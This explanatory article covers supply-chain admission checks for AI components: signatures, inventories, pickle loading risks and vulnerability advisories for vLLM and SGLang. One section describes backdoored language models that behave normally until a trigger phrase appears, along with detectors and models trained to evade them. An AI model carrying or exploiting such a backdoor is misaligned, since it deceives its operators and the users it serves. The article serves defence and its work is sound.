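# Admitting AI models and software components into a system: advisories, signatures, inventories and revocation

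## What an admission check decides

Most AI applications are built largely from parts made by others. Developers download a trained model from a public site, install code libraries that volunteers maintain, and run the result inside a packaged environment from a hardware vendor. A *component* is anything a system takes in from outside, such as a software package, container image, model, adapter, tokenizer, prompt template or dataset. An *admission check* is the procedure that decides whether a component may enter the system. It can *allow* the component, *block* it, or *quarantine* it, which means keeping it from running in production until missing evidence arrives or a person decides.

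*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call language models. Early in 2026, a compromised dependency in LiteLLM's build pipeline let attackers publish a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys. A system that installed new releases automatically had, in effect, an admission check that always returned "allow".

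### What one application takes in

A company that wants to run a customer-service assistant on its own servers might start by downloading the *weights* of an open language model, the large tables of numbers that training produced, from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of one common model file format, reports that the site held 2.7 million models in April 2026. To adapt the model to its business, the company adds an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that someone trained on top of a frozen base model. An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and loading it onto another version causes undefined behaviour. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no dependency tool records or enforces this pairing. The company also needs a *tokenizer*, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works on and must have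 a vocabulary that matches the model's.

To run all this, the developers may name a few dozen Python packages, each of which pulls in others. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 4,664 direct dependencies in 48 open-source projects typical of production AI systems. Those dependencies expand to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The company runs everything inside a *container image*, a bundle of the application, its system libraries and graphics-card software. Such an image often builds on several earlier ones, and no single manifest lists everything in it.

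A model passes through several teams before it arrives. When Google announced a tool for signing models in April 2025, it described three stages: one team trains a large foundation model, a second fine-tunes it for a task, and a third embeds it in an application. The teams may belong to different companies and pass the model on through a model hub, and an attacker can tamper with it at each handover.

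### Digests, signatures, attestations, advisories and inventories

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file's exact bytes. If a single byte changes, so does the digest. Two people whose files have the same digest can assume they hold the same file, even if the file names differ.

A *signature* is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity approved specific bytes, but it is not evidence that the bytes are good. Anyone can verify it with the signer's public key or certificate, and verification fails if the bytes have changed since signing.

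An *attestation* is a signed statement about a component, such as how it was built or what a scan found. *Software attestations*, from the documentation of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework, treats attestations as a generalisation of plain signing. A plain signature covers only the file or its digest and leaves its meaning implicit, whereas an attestation makes an explicit claim. One important kind carries *provenance*, a record of the source, build system and steps that produced a component.

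An *advisory* is a published notice that certain versions of a component are vulnerable or malicious. An *unresolved critical advisory* has the highest severity rating and covers the version being checked, and nobody has fixed the problem, mitigated it or shown that it does not apply.

A *component inventory* is a machine-readable list of what a component contains and depends on, usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM). The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies abroad, specifies a version, a producer and a digest for every part, including the dependencies of dependencies. Where the inventory's author does not know a value, the entry should read "unknown" rather than be left blank. With this list, the company can match a new advisory against everything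 it runs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has extended the idea to models, with fields for the digest of the weights, the producer and the *lineage*, which is the chain of base models, datasets and transformations behind a model.

### Four ways a component can be bad

A component can be bad because its author made a mistake, someone altered it on the way to the user, an attacker took over its publisher's account or build system, or the publisher was hostile from the start. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), a survey of five model-sharing sites, includes all four possibilities in its threat model. Evidence that rules out one of them can be useless for ruling out another.

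Unintentional flaws are common. Siddiq and colleagues ran a standard code scanner over the Hugging Face repositories that ship their own Python code and found at least one weakness in 7.7% of them, though the great majority of individual findings were minor. A signature does not reveal such flaws, because the developer signed the flawed version in good faith and the signature is valid. An advisory helps, provided the operator's inventory is good enough to show that the flawed version is present.

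An attacker can alter a file in transit on a mirror, in a proxy or in a local cache. In one scenario from Siddiq and colleagues, the attacker replaces a cached copy, and the user keeps loading it while the original repository stays clean. Digests and signatures work well against such changes if the expected digest or key reached the user by a path the attacker does not control. A digest stored beside the file on the tampered mirror does not help.

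Admission checks are less effective when the attacker is inside the publisher's organisation or accounts. Someone who steals a maintainer's credentials can upload files under a trusted name. Someone who controls the build system can obtain a valid signature on malicious code, because the legitimate system built it. Provenance can expose a release that did not come from the expected source and build system, so it catches some uploads made with stolen credentials. It may also fail against an attacker within the build system, and the operator then depends on somebody noticing the attack, on an advisory and on a quick withdrawal of the release.

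Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds a harmful payload to its code and uploads the result as an improved version. Any signature or build record for that version would be genuine. The relevant evidence here is about the publisher's identity and the model's contents: a code review, scan results, a comparison with the original model, or an advisory from someone who encountered the component earlier.

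### Why loading a model can run code

Some model file formats can hold code as well as data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into code-based and data-based ones. The main code-based format is *pickle*, Python's general method for saving objects. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library.

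A pickle file is a sequence of instructions. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs them one by one, rebuilding the model's objects. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as storing a number or a string for later instructions to use. Others import a Python function by name, call a function with arguments taken from the file, or modify an object that existed before loading began. Legitimate model files use these instructions to reconstruct complicated objects, but the format does not restrict which functions a file may import. A file can therefore import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it during loading, before the model has produced any output.

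Safetensors, a format Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, contains no instructions. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a file has a plain-text JSON header followed by the raw numbers, and the header is limited to 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external audit found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that led to code execution. GGUF, another common format for language models, is also data-based.

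Many popular model repositories still contain pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. *PickleFuzzer* cites a rise in downloads of repositories with pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper that proposes a restricted pickle loader, points out that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old file for compatibility. Some of these downloads may therefore never load a pickle. An admission check can't rely on the presence of a safetensors file in the repository, so the operator has to know which file the loader will open.

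An operator who cannot avoid pickle can scan the file or limit what the loader may import, but both methods produce false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The PickleBall loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each function as well as the function's name. On a benchmark the team built, it caught all 92 malicious samples and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. Converting the file to safetensors avoids the problem for every later user, though whoever converts it must normally load the pickle once and should do so on an isolated machine.

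A repository with safe weights can still contain unsafe code. Some models use designs that the standard loading library does not support, so their publishers supply Python files. If the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option, the library downloads these files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), including the repository for DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models.

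### Why nobody can read weights for intent

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish *symbolic* components, such as scripts and container images, from *trained* ones, such as model weights. A reviewer can infer a symbolic component's behaviour from its contents, for example by opening a Python file and seeing that it contacts an unfamiliar server. A trained component's behaviour lies in learned numbers and does not show on inspection.

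An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model learns to behave normally under almost all conditions, but to do what the attacker chose when a trigger phrase appears. A malware scanner won't detect the backdoor because the file contains no malware.

Backdoor detection has made some progress. Microsoft built a scanner that runs a model and searches for likely triggers, and reports good results on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters (a parameter is one learned number). The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that does not run the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly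 the difference acts on each word-piece in the vocabulary, and compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. The top-ranked word-piece belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

That result only slightly weakens the claim that weights are unreadable. The method failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to evade it, and the backdoors in those models worked as well as ever. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, found that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades significantly on large ones. Khilar also summarises proofs that, for certain types of network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that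 no efficient examination of the weights will detect. An attacker who can only poison the training data may have less freedom. At present, a hit from a backdoor scanner is a good reason to quarantine a model, but a clean scan is only a weak reason to admit one.

### Five questions and three outcomes

No single piece of evidence covers all four ways a component can be bad, so the check consists of several questions. Their order matters because an advisory or a signature is of little use until the operator knows exactly which file it concerns.

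1. **What is it?** The operator records the digest and exact version, and obtains or generates an inventory of the contents.
2. **Is it known to be bad?** The operator compares the component, and everything in its inventory, with published advisories.
3. **Who vouches for it?** The operator verifies the signature and confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher. A valid signature from a stranger proves only that a stranger signed.
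4. **Where did it come from?** For software the answer lies in the provenance record, and for a model also in its lineage.
5. **Can the operator withdraw it?** A *revocation path* is the working means to declare an admitted component untrusted, find it wherever it runs, and remove or replace it. The question comes before admission because the advisory that condemns a component may appear months after it.

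Some of the answers an admission check needs are often missing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated gate with the outcomes allow, quarantine and block. In its example of such a case, a team pulls a model and tokenizer from a public hub. Neither is signed, and the file format permits code to run on loading. The gate applies its format rules, scans the embedded scripts and quarantines the model. It records what is missing and what would fix the problem, such as a signature and provenance, or a repackaged file in a safe format. The team may also load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that logs what a program does. If the model starts unexpected processes or tries to reach the network, the outcome can change to block.

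Tan and colleagues offer a design and a plan for evaluating it but no measurements yet, so it is unknown how many harmless components such a gate would hold up. Any real system will also need *exceptions*, which are recorded decisions to admit a component that fails a condition. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

### Why the check cannot replace behavioural testing

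Even if the company's model passes on all five questions, it may still give customers wrong answers, because none of the questions concerns how the model behaves. An independent party can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so a model's digest authenticates the file but does not show how the model was made. Google similarly says that a signature's guarantee holds only if nobody had compromised the training infrastructure.

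A model can also be dangerous even if no attacker has tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses from ordinary training data by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The publisher may be honest but unaware of these weaknesses, and so have nothing to disclose. The company can also introduce faults itself by combining a base model, an adapter and a compressed number format that nobody has tried together before.

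Testing also misses things, especially deliberate backdoors, which stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears that a tester would have to guess. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend provenance checks and adversarial testing before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. In practice, the checks on file format and custom code have to come first, because a behavioural test must load the model, and loading may already run any code the publisher put in the file. For the same reason, the test should run in an isolated environment while the model is still in quarantine.

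## Identifying the component and listing what it contains

The company building a customer-service assistant has chosen a model, an adapter and a few dozen Python packages, but so far it has identified them only by name. A publisher can change the files behind a name by uploading new weights under an old model name or moving the tag `latest` to a different container image. The files that the company reviews on Monday may therefore not be the ones it deploys on Tuesday.

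### Fixing the exact files

The remedy is to record each file's digest at review and let production load only files that match. Container tools accept an image's SHA-256 digest in place of a tag. Python's installer, pip, can refuse any package whose digest is not on a list. On Hugging Face, a user can request a particular commit, a snapshot of the whole repository, instead of the publisher's latest upload.

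The whole snapshot matters because a model includes not just weights but also a configuration file, a tokenizer, often a template for formatting conversations, and sometimes Python code. If the company pins only the weights, the other files can still change. It should also compute the digests from the files it received, since a commit identifier does not protect against a tampered cache. However, a pinned component receives no security fixes until somebody reviews and approves a newer version.

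If the company calls a model through a provider's interface, it cannot pin the model, because it never holds the weights and so cannot compute a digest of them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider can replace the model without notice and stop serving the old one. The company could then restore its own earlier prompts and filters, but not the model it had tested them with.

### Resolving direct and indirect dependencies

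Developers usually list the packages they need in a *manifest*, often with a range of acceptable versions or no version at all. The package manager then picks compatible versions and adds the packages that those packages need, so installing from the same manifest a week later can produce different software. A *lockfile* records the exact version chosen for every direct and indirect dependency, so installing from it again should produce the same software.

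The dependency count by Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, shows how much a manifest leaves out. Their stack consists of 48 projects with documented production use, including at least one for every job in an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. They resolved the dependencies with each language's own package manager and found that 4,664 declared dependencies brought in 11,508 indirect packages. The projects' own code runs to 82.6 million lines, and their dependencies add another 309 million, nearly four times as much.

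A single company would use only part of this stack. However, the count for the whole stack is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not resolve the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, and package managers do not detect software that loads only at run time, such as graphics-card drivers.

Package managers ignore the pairing of a search index with its embedding model, just as they ignore the pairing of an adapter with its base model. An index over the company's documents works only with the embedding model that turned those documents into numbers. If the company updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the assistant retrieves worse passages and no error appears. Until some tool enforces such pairings, the operator has to record them, for instance by storing the base model's digest next to the adapter's.

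### Reading an inventory entry

Most component inventories use one of two formats: CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, or SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of a CycloneDX inventory for deepface, a Python library for face recognition. Its header gives the format version, a serial number, the time of creation and the tool that produced it. One entry describes a package called facenet-pytorch:

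| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | facenet-pytorch | Identifies the package to a human reader |
| `version` | 2.5.3 | Allows comparison with the versions in an advisory |
| `author` | A developer's name and e-mail address | Gives a contact |
| `licenses` | MIT | States the terms of use |
| `purl` | `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3` | Combines registry, name and version in one string that tools can look up |
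| `bom-ref` | The same string | Lets other entries refer to this one, for example to record a dependency |

CycloneDX has a field for digests, but this entry omits it. The operator can see which release the tool reported, but cannot use the entry to confirm that a particular file is that release.

SPDX arranges similar facts differently. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) shows an SPDX inventory that GitHub generated for a repository. The inventory's "packages" section lists version 1.0.0 of the web framework Rails with its licence and package URL, and a separate "relationships" section records that the repository depends on Rails.

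An entry for a model has the same basic fields plus others, many of them drawn from the *model card*, the page where the publisher describes the model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects the information available in a model's repository and writes it to a CycloneDX file. The table shows how often it found information to record.

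| Field in a model's entry | Content | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `type`, `version`, `purl` | Basic identification | 100% |
| `suppliedBy` | The supplier | 99.99% |
| `description` | What the model is | 99.99%, but meaningful in only 0.22% |
| `licenses` | Terms of use | 73.14% |
| `tokenizer_class` | The kind of tokenizer | 61.65% |
| `vcs` | Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
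| `datasets` | Named datasets | 39.35% |
| `hyperparameter` | Model settings | 25.40% |
| `technicalLimitations` | Known weaknesses | 16.74% |
| `safetyRiskAssessment` | Assessed risks | 9.76% |
| `intendedUse`, `informationAboutTraining` | Purpose and training method | 0% |

The tool also scores each inventory out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and the highest was only 68.7. The zeros in the last row probably reflect the tool's limits more than omissions by publishers, since it is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 model cards mentions an intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. An automated check that tests only whether the `description` field is filled would pass almost every model, although nearly all the descriptions are placeholders. None of the fields that the study measured is a digest of the weights.

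### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

The minimum elements that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 contain 17 data fields, replacing a US list from 2021 that had seven. Eight of the fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependency relationships, digest and the algorithm used to compute the digest. The other nine describe the inventory itself: its author, the author's signature, its version and timestamp, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool used to make it, and the *generation context*, meaning whether the author made the inventory before, during or after the build.

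Six practices accompany the fields. The most demanding is coverage, which asks for every component at every depth, whereas the 2021 list asked only for top-level dependencies. The aim is to let recipients conclude that a vulnerability does not affect the product if the vulnerable package is not in the inventory. Inventory authors should also distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding, issue a new inventory with every release, correct errors promptly, deliver the inventory quickly to those who need it, and use a machine-readable format. The document is guidance and creates no legal duty.

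An admission check can recompute the digest, verify the author's signature, validate the file against its format, look up the package URL in the registry, and compare the listed dependencies with what a scan finds. It cannot confirm the timestamp, the generation context or the producer's name from the component's bytes. An operator can still use these fields, for example to ask for a better inventory when the existing one was generated before the build.

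In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 minimum elements for AI, grouped into seven clusters. They supplement the general minimum elements and are also voluntary. The right-hand column below uses the same distinction between testing and reading.

| Cluster | Elements | What an admission check can test |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, version, format and its version, signature, tool and its version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship | The signature and the format |
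| System level properties (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area | The component list, against the files present |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, digest, digest algorithm, model properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references | The digest; the architecture and parameter count, against the model's files |
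| Dataset properties (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, digest, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | The digest and statistics, but only if the operator has the data |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system; link to a hardware inventory | Software versions, against the container image |
| Security properties (4) | Security controls, compliance, link to the producer's security policy, link to known vulnerabilities | Whether the links work and the certificates exist |
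| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics such as robustness; operational figures such as uptime and latency | Nothing without running the system |

Most of the AI-specific information has to be read by a person. A producer's statement about how it collected its training data or what kind of training it used can be true, false or vague, and inspecting the weights does not establish which. The model's lineage has no element of its own. It is recorded in the same free-text description as the model's capabilities and limitations, which makes it hard for a program to extract.

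In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum, because it is presented as non-mandatory and elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They add that some elements would need standards work before a program could process them. The memo proposes starting with a smaller set of fields that producers can already supply, which is sensible for an admission check. Requiring the digest, version, producer, licence and base model would be easier to enforce than requiring all 50 elements, which would collect a lot of prose that nobody can verify.

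### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to draw up a component inventory in a common machine-readable format and, as CISA notes, include it in the product's technical documentation. The term covers most commercial hardware and software on the EU market.

The legal duty is narrower than CISA's guidance. The Act requires the inventory to cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer can comply and still omit most of what a product contains. The manufacturer must show the inventory to market authorities on request but doesn't have to give it to customers, so a company that wants one from its supplier should ask for it in the contract. These duties don't apply to volunteers who publish a package or model non-commercially.

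The Act's duty to report vulnerabilities starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market before December 2027.

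### How inventories go wrong

An inventory can follow every rule of its format and still omit most of the software. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Prado, Boinot and colleagues tested three widely used generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and counted how many of the lockfile's packages each tool reported, then deleted the lockfiles and ran the tools on the manifests alone. Wang and colleagues compared the output of several tools with a reference list of dependencies for up to 100 Python projects. The table shows the average share of packages found. The first three columns of results come from Prado and colleagues, and the last from Wang and colleagues, who used older versions of the tools.

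| Tool | JavaScript, lockfile | Rust, lockfile | Rust, manifest only | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 3.2% | 43.0% |

Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy returned an empty inventory for both languages. An automated check could pass this inventory because the file is valid and lists no vulnerable packages. The check should treat an inventory with no components as missing.

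The JavaScript results for Syft and Trivy understate how well the tools work, because both are designed to leave out *development dependencies*, the packages that developers use for testing and building but do not ship. In one project, Syft reported all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. This omission is reasonable for a company that only runs the finished product, but a company that builds the software needs the full list because, as Prado and colleagues note, attackers have also targeted development packages.

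The Python results matter most for AI, since much of the field's software is written in Python. About three quarters of the dependencies in the reference list had no explicit version, and tools differ in how they handle that. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, found that Syft and Trivy failed every Python test for managed packages except the one with an exact version, because by default they do not guess missing versions. Other tools look up or install a current version, which may differ from the one in the product. GitHub's own generator performed best in the study by Wang and colleagues, at 58.5%, but that figure is based on only 36 projects.

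Different inventory tools also describe the same project differently. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 repositories and found that, on average, two tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the programming language. Agreement between tools was no better a year later, and each tool's new version agreed with its old one on only about half the packages. An operator who updates a tool may therefore see hundreds of apparent changes in a component that has not changed. Recording the tool's name and version, as CISA asks, makes these differences easier to explain.

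A lockfile describes only the source project. The finished container image that the company will run also holds system libraries and anything the build process added. An admission check should therefore scan the image or archive after the build. Syft, Trivy and cdxgen can all examine finished packages as well as source code.

A scanner can miss code that did not arrive through a package manager. Reichmann and colleagues wrote small programs in six languages, each including a known component in a particular way, and ran five scanners on them. Most scanners found packages that a package manager had installed. None found a component whose source file the developers had copied into the project, or the standard C library when a program in another language called it. Only cdxgen and Syft found a library that the build had merged into the finished program, and only in Java.

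These gaps matter because copying is common and Python packages often rely on compiled code. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copied and pasted. They also cite Pillow, a Python image library whose C components can have memory errors that ordinary Python code does not. CISA suggests that authors list copied code as if it were a separate version of the original project, but only the developer who copied the code is likely to know it is there. The operator therefore cannot yet draw the conclusion that CISA's coverage rule is meant to allow when a package is absent from a generated inventory.

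Inventories also often lack anything that ties them to the files they describe. In tests by Prado and colleagues, Syft and Trivy recorded no digests, while cdxgen recorded them for about 98% of components. cdxgen had only the lockfile to work from, so its digests presumably identify the files an installer should fetch rather than the files someone shipped. Without digests, nobody could tell from the inventory that a package had been rebuilt or altered under the same name and version.

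The publisher can close this gap by putting the digest of the finished component in the inventory and signing the inventory. The operator then recomputes the digest and rejects the inventory if the result differs from the recorded digest. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for research systems that handle sensitive data. Its extension of CycloneDX records the SHA-256 digests of the model file, the container image in which the model ran, and the results the model produced.

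### When there is no inventory

An operator that finds no usable inventory can block the component, generate an inventory locally, or quarantine the component while asking the publisher for one. Blocking is the easiest rule to write and puts pressure on publishers, but applied to every component it would stop almost all work. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined inventories that GitHub generated for 10,000 popular repositories, and none met even the 2021 minimum, because the supplier's name was missing. Blocking makes more sense for commercial suppliers, who can be held to a contract, and for components that will handle secrets or run with broad privileges.

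Generating an inventory locally is a better default for open-source packages and models, because it describes the files the company actually holds, which a publisher's list may not. The operator can compute a digest for every file, list the packages a scanner recognises, identify the file formats and flag custom code. The operator should do this on an isolated machine, because some tools install a project's dependencies to list them, and installation can run code from the packages.

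A local scan does not show which code the developers copied from elsewhere, which compiler and settings they used, or which libraries the build merged into a compiled file. For a model, the operator can often read the architecture and number of parameters from the files, but must rely on the publisher's claims about the training data, the training method and the identity of the base model. If the publisher leaves out a fact, the operator cannot tell whether the publisher is withholding it or does not know it. The locally generated inventory should mark every field the scan cannot fill as "unknown" and name the operator, not the publisher, as its author.

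Quarantine makes sense when one of those unknowns would change the decision. An unexplained compiled file in a package that will have access to customer data is a good reason to wait for an answer, but a missing licence field in a small test tool is not. The published studies measure how complete inventories are but do not compare the three responses in practice, so there are no figures for how many harmful components each response would stop or how much work it would delay. For the assistant, the company could reasonably generate inventories for its open-source packages and its model, and hold back only the components whose inventories have gaps it would not accept in production.

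## Checking for unresolved critical advisories

The company can now compare its incomplete inventory with published advisories. A scanner does this in seconds. It takes more work to decide which matches should block a component, what to do when an advisory lacks the details a scanner needs, and how far to trust a result of "no matches".

### Matching an advisory to a component

Suppose the company runs its model with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a language model and answers requests to it, and the inventory lists version 0.13.0. A critical vulnerability in vLLM became public on 2 February 2026. The table shows the parts of the advisory needed to match it against the inventory, taken from GitLab's advisory database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) and *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

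| Part | Value for the vLLM flaw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `CVE-2026-22778`, also `GHSA-4r2x-xpjr-7cvv` and `PYSEC-2026-565` | Links entries about the same flaw in different databases |
| Product | `vllm`, or `cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm` | Identifies the software |
| Affected versions | From 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 | Determines whether the installed version has the flaw |
| Fixed version | 0.14.1 | Gives the version to upgrade to |
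| Severity | 9.8 out of 10 | Ranks the flaw against others |

Version 0.13.0 is in the affected range, but a scanner has to compare versions number by number to detect this. If it compared them as plain text, it would sort 0.13.0 before 0.8.3, because the character 1 comes before 8, and would wrongly clear it.

The flaw has three identifiers because several organisations catalogue it. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the global numbering system for security flaws, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. GitHub's advisory numbers start with GHSA, and the Python community's start with PYSEC. *OSV* (Open Source Vulnerabilities) is a free database that combines advisories from many sources. The PYSEC entry for the vLLM flaw appeared on 29 June, almost five months after the CVE, so a scanner that relied on PYSEC entries alone would have missed the flaw until then. The operator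 should query several sources and use the identifiers to merge duplicates.

Databases also name products differently. OSV uses the package's name in its registry, which a scanner can read straight from the package URL in the inventory. The US *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD) uses a separate naming scheme, CPE, and somebody has to assign a CPE name to each flaw before a scanner can use it to find a match.

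### When a critical advisory is unresolved

The severity score comes from the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which rates 9.0 and above as critical. The vLLM flaw scores 9.8 because an attacker can exploit it over the network without an account, special conditions or any action by a user, and can then read data, change it or stop the service.

The attack combines two weaknesses. When vLLM receives an invalid image, it returns an error message that contains an address from the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, but according to INCIBE, the leak cuts the number of guesses an attacker needs from four billion to about eight. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video, which causes a decoder in the video libraries that vLLM uses to write past the end of its allotted memory. The attacker can use this to run commands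 on the server.

An advisory of critical severity is *unresolved* when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The version in hand is affected.
2. Nobody has applied a fix.
3. The operator has not accepted a statement that attackers cannot reach the flaw in this product or deployment.
4. The operator has not recorded a working mitigation.

The company's copy of vLLM meets the first condition. It also meets the second, unless a distributor copied the fix into version 0.13.0 without changing the version number. Some Linux vendors do this, which causes false alarms in scanners that check only version numbers.

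The third condition usually depends on a *VEX* (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable record of whether a known flaw affects a particular product. Its status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Only "not affected" settles the third condition, and that status should come with a reason. According to GitLab's entry, the vLLM flaw does not affect deployments that don't serve a video model. If the customer-service assistant handles only text, the company can write its own VEX statement for that deployment and resolve the advisory without upgrading.

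Such a statement is true only while the configuration stays the same. If the company later switches to a model that accepts video, the old statement would hide a flaw that attackers can now reach. The company can prevent this by recording the digests of the model and the container image in the statement, so that the admission check stops applying the statement when either one changes.

If the assistant accepts video, the company can upgrade to 0.14.1 or mitigate the flaw, for example by having a gateway reject images and video links before they reach vLLM. The company needs to test the mitigation and record the reason for it, because a later administrator may otherwise remove the gateway rule without knowing why it is there. Until the company has upgraded or mitigated the flaw, the advisory is unresolved and vLLM should not enter production.

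### When the advisory is incomplete

A flaw in SGLang, another program for serving models, shows what happens when the version range is missing. SGLang's reranking function, which sorts search results by relevance, runs a chat template from the model's files without restricting what the template can do, so anyone who can get the company to load a model with a malicious template can run Python code on the server. The flaw became public on 20 April 2026 and also has a severity score of 9.8.

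The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), lists the affected version as `8f3097e`, which is a single source-code commit, not a release. The machine-readable advisory from CERT/CC (2026), the US centre that coordinated the disclosure, has an empty product list. A scanner cannot use either record to determine whether a release such as SGLang 0.5.9 is affected. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an entry in a security company's database, lists all versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

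There was also no patch at first. CERT/CC had received no response from SGLang's maintainers and recommended rendering the templates in a restricted environment (The Hacker News, 2026). An operator could only make that change, block the reranking function, or refuse to admit SGLang. An admission check should treat an advisory with no usable version range as a possible match and quarantine the component until a person has reviewed it.

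Incomplete records are likely to become more common. The NVD's analysts, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to try to *enrich* every CVE by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST ended that policy on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

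NIST now gives priority to three groups of CVEs: flaws that CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it (The Hacker News, 2026). ITPro reports a target of one business day for the first group. All other CVEs still appear in the database, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has already supplied one.

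None of the three priority groups is specific to AI. An AI library might qualify because a federal agency uses it, but a company outside government can't easily predict which ones will. The vLLM flaw came early enough to get a CPE name, which INCIBE's entry included by 23 February. Today, a similar flaw in a library outside those groups could stay in the NVD for months with no product list. A scanner that matches on CPE names would then show the operator the same clean result as for a library with no known flaws.

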